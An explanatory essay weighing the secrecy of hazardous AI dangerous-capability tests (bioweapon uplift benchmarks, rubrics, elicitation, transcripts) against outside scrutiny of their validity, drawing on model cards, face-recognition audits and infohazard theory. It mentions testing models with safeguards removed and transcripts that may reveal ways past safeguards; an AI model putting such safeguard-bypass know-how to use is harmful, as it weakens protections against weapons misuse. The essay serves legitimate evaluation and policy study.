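# Secrecy of Hazardous AI Test Content and Outside Scrutiny of Validity Claims

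## Dangerous capability tests, validity and what is kept closed

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon. Leading AI companies run these tests on new models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The tests are a key part of the companies' safety policies, the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

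The public learns of the results mainly from the model report, also called a model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a model. These reports usually include scores and a summary of the method, but rarely the whole test. Consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a call for comments from the US standards institute.

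Most of what follows concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can run again on each new model. It also covers red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of a model and judge what they obtain, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. SecureBio, which builds biological tests, estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large enough uplift study costs millions. Developers therefore cannot repeat uplift studies for every release, and they rely on benchmarks for much of their testing.

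### How a result enters a safety claim

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. On this view, danger depends on who is using the model. Advice that would save an amateur months may not help a state laboratory, or an amateur who lacks the equipment to follow it. So the claim "this model does not give novices serious help" involves a particular kind of person, a particular harmful outcome, and a comparison with what that person could do using textbooks and a search engine. Researchers call the difference the model makes "uplift".

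In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it considered Claude Sonnet 5 to give only "limited" uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, but that it was uncertain.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1, shows more clearly how test scores led to a claim. A model crosses the company's threshold for help to novices if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Three automated tests are relevant to this threshold. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On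 a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening done by DNA synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, while even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross the threshold and applied the safeguards it would apply if the model did. To reach this conclusion, the company had to weigh conflicting results against cut-offs it had set itself.

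### One test from beginning to end

Suppose sourdough bread were dangerous, and a developer had to find out whether its model brings a beginner closer to a finished loaf. The test below and its numbers are invented, but it has the parts of a real test.

A developer can share each part of a test with some people and withhold it from others. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a form of tiered disclosure, in which different groups have access to different levels of information. It has three levels of access: the public; trusted networks of researchers, government agencies and other developers; and only the developer and, where appropriate, government. The brief concerns biology, but its categories also apply to other subjects.

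The work starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and where they would get stuck. In this example, it describes a person with an ordinary kitchen who follows a recipe until the dough goes wrong, then gives up. The developer can publish the general subject and the research question. The Forum would share a fully specified threat model, including the exact points at which amateurs fail, only with trusted contacts, and would keep it mostly private where the possible harm is very large.

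Next the testers write the test items, which are individual questions or tasks, perhaps 120 of them. In one item, the dough has hardly risen after six hours in a cold kitchen and the model has to advise the baker. The Forum recommends that developers publish one example item, without its hazardous details, and restrict private datasets to developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them. There are also reasons other than hazard to keep items private. Published items can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, a problem known as contamination. An outside evaluator may therefore want to keep items even from the developer. A company may also keep an expensive test private because it regards the test as its property.

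Multiple-choice items need an answer key, and open-ended ones need a rubric, the written criteria for scoring an answer. For the cold kitchen question, graders might give two points for blaming the temperature, two for a workable remedy and one for explaining how the baker will know the dough is ready. The key and rubric can be more sensitive than the items, because a list of ways dough fails is little use to a beginner, while a list of remedies could serve as instructions. The Forum's brief has no separate entry for keys and rubrics; presumably they belong with the private dataset. Some rubrics are harmless, however. Anthropic published the full scale its experts used to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1, which runs from nothing beyond a simple web search to insights that few experts could supply.

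Human graders can score a model's answers, or an autograder (another AI model or a program) can. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who use an autograder to report which model did the grading, how they modified it, and whether they compared it with human graders or other autograders. Developers can disclose all of this without revealing any test items.

Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The bread testers might use a version of the model that does not refuse, give it web search and allow ten attempts at each item. The Forum puts such details in the trusted tier because they could also help someone misuse the model. It notes that many experts would rather make them public, and suggests that developers could at least publish the hours they spent on elicitation or the general kind of tools they used.

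A test run produces transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did. If the model answered well, the transcript contains whatever the answer key contains, perhaps in a more usable form, and it may also show how to get past a safeguard. The Forum shares specific vulnerabilities of this kind only with those who have to act on them, and allows wider sharing once the developer has fixed them or after a set time, for example twelve months.

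Finally, the developer scores the model and interprets the result. Suppose the model earns 74 per cent of the points, professional bakers 70 and beginners with a search engine 35. The Forum would normally publish headline figures like these, unless they confirmed a specific new threat, and would leave the detailed interpretation to trusted networks. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* an ability, because outsiders most need to examine that claim and publishing the details would reveal less hazardous information.

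Developers can let outsiders examine closed material without publishing it. One way is an attestation, a signed statement by an independent party that it has seen the withheld material and what it found. McCaslin and colleagues recommend one when a developer leaves sensitive details out of its report. Several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A developer can go further by hosting an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer whose access inside the company is close to that of its own staff.

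### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that the testers say they are measuring. If a model scores 74 per cent on the bread test, for example, the question is whether that score shows that it can help a beginner bake. The idea comes from psychological testing, which measures traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists once divided validity into separate types. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), called that division fragmented and argued for a single concept that covers both what a score means and how people use it.

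On the modern view, validity is an argument that leads from a score to a claim. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for medical educators, describes a version by the measurement theorist Michael Kane with four inferences, any of which can fail. First, the mark given to an answer has to reflect the quality of the answer. Second, marks on these 120 items have to represent performance on all the items the testers could have written, which they will not do if every item concerns rising and none concerns the oven. Third, performance on the test has to carry over to real kitchens, where a beginner may not recognise the sticky dough that the model describes well. Fourth, the real ability has to justify the decision based on it.

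The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of three American professional bodies, recognise five sources of evidence for such an argument. *Validating assessments* (Sireci and Padilla, 2014) lists them as test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables and the consequences of testing. For AI tests, it helps to regroup them slightly.

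Content evidence concerns whether the items fairly sample the ability. Experienced bakers could read all 120 items and report what is missing. Internal structure concerns how the items relate to one another. A model that does well on half of the fermentation items should do well on the other half. If it does not, the total score may be mostly noise. Agreement with other measures means that scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same skill, and do not simply follow something else, such as general reading ability.

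A claim about danger depends most on whether a test predicts real outcomes, which is hard to establish. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying one out. The trial does not prove safety, even for the models it used. SecureBio warns that people may infer "no risk" from a trial whose design could not have detected the risk.

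The quality of grading is also evidence about whether a test is valid, and it needs separate attention in AI tests because so much of the grading is automatic. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring in its DNA test may fail some approaches that could work and pass designs that would not yield a functioning virus.

Many developers use proxy tests, which replace the dangerous ability with something safer or easier to measure. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates public biology tests from private ones whose tasks map directly to harmful agents or to deliberate proxies for them. Using a proxy adds a step to the validity argument, because someone has to show that the proxy task and the dangerous one draw on the same ability.

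AI researchers often give no argument for validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report a benchmark result as though it were the capability. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These were published academic benchmarks, so thin evidence of validity is not limited to secret tests.

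### Three questions that people confuse

A reviewer can use the test records to check whether the testers ran the test as they describe it, including which version of the model they used, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the graders kept to the rubric. Such details can change a score considerably. For example, Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered them. Someone with the logs could confirm that without knowing any biology.

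Even a test that is run honestly may not measure the danger it is meant to measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares two geography tasks, naming the capital of Laos from memory and picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, which are evidence of different things. In the same way, she argues, a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol has not directly shown that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that the results of its own DNA test are a poor guide to whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

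Even a good measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. In AI testing, the most common gap is between a low score and the conclusion that the model cannot do the task. SecureBio treats scores as typically lower bounds, since a determined user with time and money may get more out of a model than the testers did. A low score is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the elicitation was thorough.

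People can also accept a conclusion but find the reasoning behind it unclear. Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, and it judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model is unlikely to cross the threshold, but objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and that one automated test may have allowed the model too little computation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz likewise accepted the company's decision on the next model, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

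### The conflict

AI ethics researchers, whose work produced datasheets for datasets and model cards, have long held that developers should document their systems openly enough for outsiders to check them. Otherwise the public has to take a company's word that its product is safe. But developers and biosecurity specialists point out that parts of a dangerous capability test may be an infohazard, which is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. They also worry about attention hazard, the risk that publicity points harmful actors to a method or weakness they would have overlooked. The need for scrutiny and the need for secrecy conflict most in the best tests. SecureBio observes that a highly valid test follows a specific threat as closely as possible, which may oblige its makers to keep the whole dataset private and forgo outside scrutiny. A test that follows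 the threat less closely is easier to publish, but readers could check every item and still not know whether it measures the danger.

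## The case for open documentation and public audits

The AI ethics case for openness began with ordinary products. By 2018 companies were selling software that classified faces, screened job applicants and scored online comments for abuse, and buyers could learn little about the data behind it or how well it worked. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents even its simplest components, with a datasheet listing operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

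### What datasheets and model cards record

A datasheet is a set of written answers to several dozen questions about why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others should and should not use it for, who may have it and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they advise creators to read all of them before collecting any data. They oppose automating the process because they want creators to examine their own assumptions while they can still change the dataset. In early trials at two large American technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped under one heading, so Gebru and colleagues moved each question to the stage of work it concerned.

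*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document to accompany a trained model, and today's model reports are also called model cards after it. The original card was one or two pages long. It listed the model's developer and version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the performance measures, the test data, the results and any caveats. If the developer used a cut-off, such as the score above which software labels a comment abusive, the card was supposed to state it and explain the choice.

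Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for separate groups of people, because an average can hide a model's failure on one group. One of their two sample cards covered a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its makers later reduced the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have helped the team find it sooner. They also wanted the test data to include datasets that anyone can obtain, so that third parties could verify the results. A developer cannot meet that request if its only test of a dangerous ability uses private questions.

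### Why the maker's word is not enough

Honest and competent people overlook things. Mitchell and colleagues note that biases in several commercial products came to light only after the products' errors had harmed people. Even a public body with nothing to sell can miss a problem. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of NIST, which tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside audit raised the matter, NIST measured these differences and found that software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

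The people who build a test may also choose its content for convenience. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how GLUE's creators chose the tasks for this well-known test of language understanding. They gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, format and whether models still had room to improve. The finished test did not properly cover negation, among other things. ImageNet, an equally influential set of labelled photographs, drew 45 per cent of its images from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. Critics could establish all this because the creators had published their data and explained their choices.

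Openness also matters because people disagree about which mistakes are worse. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system. Its operators mainly want it not to miss anyone they are looking for, while the people under surveillance mainly want it not to pick out the wrong person. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, and technical facts alone can't determine where to set it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore include people affected by a model among the intended readers of its card, and hope the card can help those people seek a remedy. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues add that internal reviewers attend mostly to regulators and customers. A company that sells policing software tends to think first of the police, though the software also affects the safety of the people being policed.

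If a developer sets the cut-off on a biological danger test too high, people who have never used the model bear the risk of an epidemic, and if it sets the cut-off too low, biologists with legitimate questions get refusals. Both groups have reason to contest the cut-off, and to do so they need to know why the developer chose it. It is less clear that they need to see the test questions, since they also have an interest in keeping those from attackers.

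Developers' self-interest is another reason for open documentation and public audits. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this a milestone towards general AI. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, cheated on ImageNet to improve its marketing. Raji and colleagues, who report both cases in the benchmark paper, argue that calling a test "general" often lets its makers avoid documenting what it leaves out.

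*Outsider Oversight* has the best evidence on self-interest, most of it from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firm they were inspecting did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. In AI, the hiring company HireVue commissioned an audit that covered its documentation for only one of its assessments and included no independent tests of its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

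Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no better than a company's review of itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and need not act on the findings. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective because it comes from so many fields. They also value internal audits, as long as nobody relies on them alone. Dangerous capability tests differ from car inspections, but an evaluator who wants another contract from the developer has an incentive to be lenient, much as a car inspector does.

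### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known public audit of AI products. It tested three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. None of the companies reported in its documentation how its program had performed on existing tests of this task.

The researchers first found that 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people in two existing sets of test photographs had lighter skin. A program could do well on those sets and still fail on many darker faces, so the researchers built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three people labelled each portrait by gender and by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type.

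The programs were right 87.9 to 93.7 per cent of the time overall, but most of their errors involved one group. A company might have used the overall figures to show that its product was ready for sale.

| Error rate, 2017 (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
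| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the pattern. Every error that Microsoft's program made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

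Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The second audit also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not covered. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37 per cent and Kairos's was 22.50 per cent, close to the other companies' rates before the first audit.

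This is good evidence, but not proof, that public audits change products. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so nobody knows whether they were improving without publicity. The three companies in the first audit could also download the test photographs and tune their programs to them.

A third audit partly resolves the second doubt. *Saving Face* (2020), by Raji, Gebru and colleagues, tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which the earlier audits had left out, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the same four groups. On gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.10 for Clarifai, so the improvement had carried over to new faces. On age, which the earlier audits had not tested, the gap was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon. These two companies seem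 to have fixed the problem that auditors had publicised and left a similar one alone.

These audits had advantages that tests for dangerous biological knowledge lack. The researchers needed no special access because the companies sold the programs to the public, and any reader could look at a portrait and see whether the label was wrong. The portraits showed members of parliament, so sharing them would not help anyone build a weapon. Outsiders who test a released model for dangerous biological knowledge usually face safeguards that make it refuse, and few people can judge whether its advice would work in a laboratory.

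### A datasheet for a hazardous biology test

Suppose a developer commissions 200 open-ended questions to test whether a model can help a beginner fix failed experiments with dangerous viruses. The table lists shortened versions of fifteen of the main datasheet questions, with invented answers. The last column is a judgement about what the developer could publish without helping an attacker.

| Datasheet question | What the developer could write | Answerable in public? |
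|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To test whether a model can help beginners when virus work fails | Yes |
| Who created it and who paid? | A contractor, paid by the developer | Yes |
| What does each entry represent? | One failed laboratory step; the viruses and steps stay closed | In part |
| How many entries are there? | 200 | Yes |
| Is it a representative sample of a larger set? | It covers 41 of the 60 steps on the experts' list; the list stays closed | In part |
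| Does each entry have a target answer? | A rubric worth up to five points; its contents stay closed | In part |
| Does it contain errors or noise? | Reviewers rejected 14 draft questions, mostly as ambiguous; the drafts stay closed | In part |
| What outside resources does it rely on? | Scientific papers, but a list would give an attacker a reading guide | No |
| Who collected the data, and for what pay? | Twelve virologists at a daily rate, without their names | Yes |
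| How did you validate the procedure? | A second expert answered each question without seeing the rubric; the two agreed on 83 per cent | Yes |
| Where can others find the raw data? | Drafts and reviewers' notes, all closed | No |
| What should nobody use it for? | To prove that a model with a low score is harmless | Yes |
| Will outsiders receive it? | Yes, one government institute | Yes |
| Do export controls or other rules apply? | Yes, to some entries; which ones stays closed | In part |
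| Will you publish corrections? | The number of corrections and their effect on scores, without the text | In part |

The developer could answer seven of the fifteen questions in public, six in part and two not at all. Much can be public because a datasheet mostly describes the data and need not reproduce it. From the public answers, a critic could learn who funded the test, how many experts wrote it and how often they agreed, and a weak test might fail on any of these points.

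A more serious problem with the partial answers is that a reader learns the questions cover 41 of 60 steps but cannot tell whether beginners usually give up at one of the other 19. If they do, the test may miss the danger altogether, and only someone with the list of steps would notice.

Gebru and colleagues hope that a good datasheet will help other researchers repeat a study by letting them reconstruct a dataset they cannot obtain. But an attacker might use a datasheet to reconstruct a hazardous test. Answers in the datasheet that are harmless individually could together reveal which steps the experts thought hardest, so the developer has to review the datasheet as a whole as well as line by line.

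Even a complete datasheet would not settle whether the test is valid. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains or to demonstrate construct validity, though it may give enough information to show that validity is lacking.

### Limits that the ethics authors accept

None of these authors asks for everything to be public. The datasheet has questions on confidential material, sensitive personal data and export controls, and a creator who answers them may have good reason not to release the dataset. Gebru and colleagues also warn that a datasheet takes time to write and may expose a company to legal risk or accidentally reveal proprietary information. Mitchell and colleagues let developers leave private information and proprietary training techniques out of a model card.

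They also acknowledge a drawback of this concession, which is that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity. They doubt that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards, so they recommend using cards alongside other checks, including third-party audits and adversarial testing.

*Saving Face* describes harms that an audit itself can cause. The celebrity photographs came from a collection with far fewer Black people than white people, so balancing the groups in the test set made a Black person's picture twice as likely to be included. The people the audit was supposed to protect therefore bore more of the privacy risk. None of the celebrities had consented to a face recognition test.

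Publishing the test set also shortens its useful life. The celebrity photographs came from a public collection, so a company could include them in its training data. Raji and colleagues thought products would inevitably overfit to the set, doing well on those pictures without improving in general. This is an earlier form of the contamination problem. They report that companies also became wary of audits. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its public service, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after an audit included it. Both changes kept some developers from using flawed products, but made the products harder to audit while business customers might still have been using them.

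*Saving Face* concludes that an audit of this kind can justify halting a product but cannot, by itself, justify releasing one. Developers often cite a low score on a dangerous capability test as a reason to release a model. If the paper is right, a low score needs more support than a high one.

The proposals in *Outsider Oversight* leave considerable room for secrecy. Existing oversight systems already protect some information. NIST lets companies submit face recognition models for testing through an interface that protects the models. The US body that oversees financial auditors does not publish certain defects it finds in an audit firm if the firm corrects them within twelve months. The Food and Drug Administration publishes a summary of a medical device's safety and effectiveness, with limited data, after removing confidential information. Raji and colleagues want a similar arrangement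 for AI, with a register of all audits and at least a summary of each, open to the public or to vetted people. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them. A company could still keep some information confidential, but it would no longer decide alone who examines it and what the public learns.

### Danger claims and the developers' reply

These works mostly concern bias in everyday products, but their objections also apply to claims about weapons. A phrase such as "biological risk" can be as vague as "language understanding". In the benchmark paper, Raji and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure concrete, limited tasks and that their makers present them as such. A reader who cannot see a biology test must rely on the developer's account of how limited its tasks are.

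A low score helps a developer release its model, but a high score can also be commercially useful, because it suggests that the model is unusually capable and may attract customers and investors. A high score has drawbacks too, since Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Mythos 5.1 after mixed results. Still, because either result could benefit the developer, a sceptic can suspect it whatever the score. That suspicion isn't evidence that a particular score is wrong, but when the test is closed, outsiders have little evidence to confirm or dispel it.

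Developers reply that face recognition is a poor comparison because publishing portraits creates a privacy problem, while publishing questions and answers about making a weapon could help someone make it. They can also point to contamination, which the ethics researchers themselves expected, and to the details that several developers already share with government institutes.

Some governments accept much of this. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), members of an international network of government AI evaluators recommend as much transparency as possible by default, but say that some datasets on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards cannot safely be public. For those datasets, they recommend that evaluators explain how they created and validated the data, describe the contents in general terms, and possibly include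 some artificial examples. This is close to the datasheet in the table above.

The post also shows how much an evaluator can report without any hazard. For almost every score, it recommends reporting a confidence interval, which is the range of results to expect from repeating the test with similar questions. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 74 to 89, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Its advice on grading is harder to follow, because ISED calls for evaluators to make clear the rubric they give to human graders, which in a hazardous test may be more sensitive than the questions.

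Developers have a strong case for withholding questions, rubrics and lists of sources. Their case is much weaker for withholding the number of experts, how closely the experts agreed, the uncertainty in a score, the reason for a cut-off and who paid for the review. An attacker gains almost nothing from those facts, so a developer needs some other justification for leaving them out.

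## The case for withholding hazardous test content

Biosecurity was once mainly about dangerous materials, such as virus samples, and the people who could get hold of them. As biotechnology advances, information is becoming the greater worry, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Once a few thousand people have copied a page of instructions, nobody can lock it up or destroy it as a laboratory can with a sample.

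### How true information helps an attacker

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways that true information can increase risk. Specific data, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can save an attacker work. A general idea can be dangerous without details if a skilled reader can fill them in, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. Attention hazard arises because attackers have more ways of doing harm than they can investigate. Anyone who helps them narrow the options adds to the risk, even by pointing to papers that have been in libraries for years.

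Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of the last kind. When other countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began its bioterror programme because of American concern about bioterrorism.

Most attacks require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argue that the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous, because it removes the most difficulty. That piece may be the practical know-how for carrying out a technique, which scientists seldom include in their papers, rather than an experimental result.

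The hazard also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy discoveries already, so sharing those adds little risk. But publicising even an easy discovery can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would never make it themselves.

### Why a good test can be hazardous

People who write dangerous capability tests look for the steps where people fail, because questions about easy steps would not show whether a model makes any difference. In the invented bread test, someone who read all 120 questions would learn that experienced bakers worry a great deal about a cold kitchen and hardly at all about the brand of flour. This information may all be public, but a beginner with a shelf of baking books does not know which pages matter. He could learn that from the questions, and learn what to do from the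 answer key.

A rubric can contain practical know-how that the published literature lacks, because experts have to write some of it down for graders to recognise a good answer. Lewis and colleagues think the absence of such know-how from scientific papers may be an important barrier to misuse.

Test items, like the answers in a datasheet, also become more hazardous as more of them are published. A question that was safe to publish when the other 119 were secret may not be safe once a hundred of them are public.

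### Many holders and one irreversible decision

Several companies, contractors and government institutes write tests about the same few difficult steps, and any one of them could publish its tests. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well.

Suppose that N people hold the same information and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person's error is large enough to make publication look worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

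P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value of publishing is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone publishes wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes is about 50 per cent with four people and about 82 per cent with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

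Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or require a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, two people should each publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. The problem is worse when the act is irreversible, and a developer can publish a withheld question later but cannot take back a published one. But withholding can also have permanent effects. If a flawed test persuades a developer to release a model that anyone can download, nobody can recall the model.

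The argument has limits. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, calls it a mistake to think that the curse affects agents as such, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational people can allow for it. They also consider a possible counterexample: Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. They reply that people may remember the lone acts that turned out well and forget the others, and that such a vote could include outsiders.

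The model assumes that people judge independently and for the common good, which may not be true of AI developers. If four developers all keep their tests closed, they may have reached the same view of the hazard separately, or they may share a commercial interest in secrecy, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the hazard than it looks. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If a developer, its contractor and a government institute must all agree before a test comes out, the most cautious of them decides, and too little gets published.

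### Weighing scrutiny against misuse

These considerations fit into a rough inequality. Publishing a piece of test material is worthwhile if

gain from scrutiny > chance that a capable reader lacks the information × added chance of success × harm

The "capable reader" here is someone who would misuse the material and has the skill to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that publication most helps attackers of intermediate skill, in a "Goldilocks zone" where they can use a finding but could not have made it. A leading expert would discover the information anyway, and a complete amateur could not apply it.

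Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that such a reader exists and lacks the information, that the information raises the chance of a successful attack by 1 in 1,000, and that an attack would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths from publishing is then ten, or a hundred if the attack would kill ten million.

The size of the potential harm counts both for and against secrecy, because much of the gain from scrutiny is a lower chance of the same catastrophe. Suppose an attack would kill one million people, and publishing the test content adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of it, or ten expected deaths. Suppose also that public criticism has a 1 in 50 chance of exposing a flaw in the test, and that fixing the flaw stops a release that would have carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack. Publication then prevents twenty expected deaths, twice as many as it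 causes. The ratio is the same if the attack would kill ten million, so a large enough harm does not always settle the matter in favour of secrecy.

The better argument for secrecy is that vetted experts might find most of the flaws without publication. If they would find nine-tenths of the flaws that the public would find, then publishing to everyone instead of showing only the experts would prevent only two more deaths and cause ten. Showing only the experts fits the rule that Lewis and colleagues propose, which is to disclose hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. The argument supports keeping questions from the public, but hardly supports keeping them from every outsider.

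Nobody has reliable numbers for any of this. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. They add that this makes information that clarifies the hazard very valuable. A sound capability test provides such information, which is a reason to want flaws in these tests found.

The balance differs from one part of a test to another:

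- **An item.** A single question gives critics and attackers little. The full set is much more useful to both. Critics need it to see what the test leaves out, and an attacker gets the experts' list of difficult steps.
- **An answer key.** Where every textbook has the answer, the key adds little to anyone's chance of success. Where the question concerns a hard step, it may add more than anything else in the test. Critics could use it to catch wrong answers, but only specialists could do so, and a developer can show it to specialists privately.
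- **A rubric.** The number of points, the levels of the scale and the rules for resolving disagreements are harmless and help critics a good deal. The descriptions of a good answer can be as hazardous as the key.
- **A transcript.** Correct answers can be as hazardous here as in the key. Wrong ones are mostly safer, unless a grader has explained the mistakes.
- **An overall score.** This adds almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success, though it may suggest which model to try. Scores for each step are riskier, because they show which parts of the work the model does well.

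The full set of items and the rubric would help critics most in judging a test's validity, but they are also among the most dangerous parts to publish.

### Misuse, cheating and commercial confidentiality

Danger is only one reason to keep a test closed. Bostrom begins his paper with cases where nearly everyone accepts some ignorance, including national security, trade secrets and the challenges people set for games and study. Test developers can cite all three, but they justify withholding different things from different people.

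The risk of misuse justifies withholding material from anyone who might misuse or leak it, for as long as it would help an attacker. This period may last long after the developer has stopped using the test. The risk does not justify withholding harmless material.

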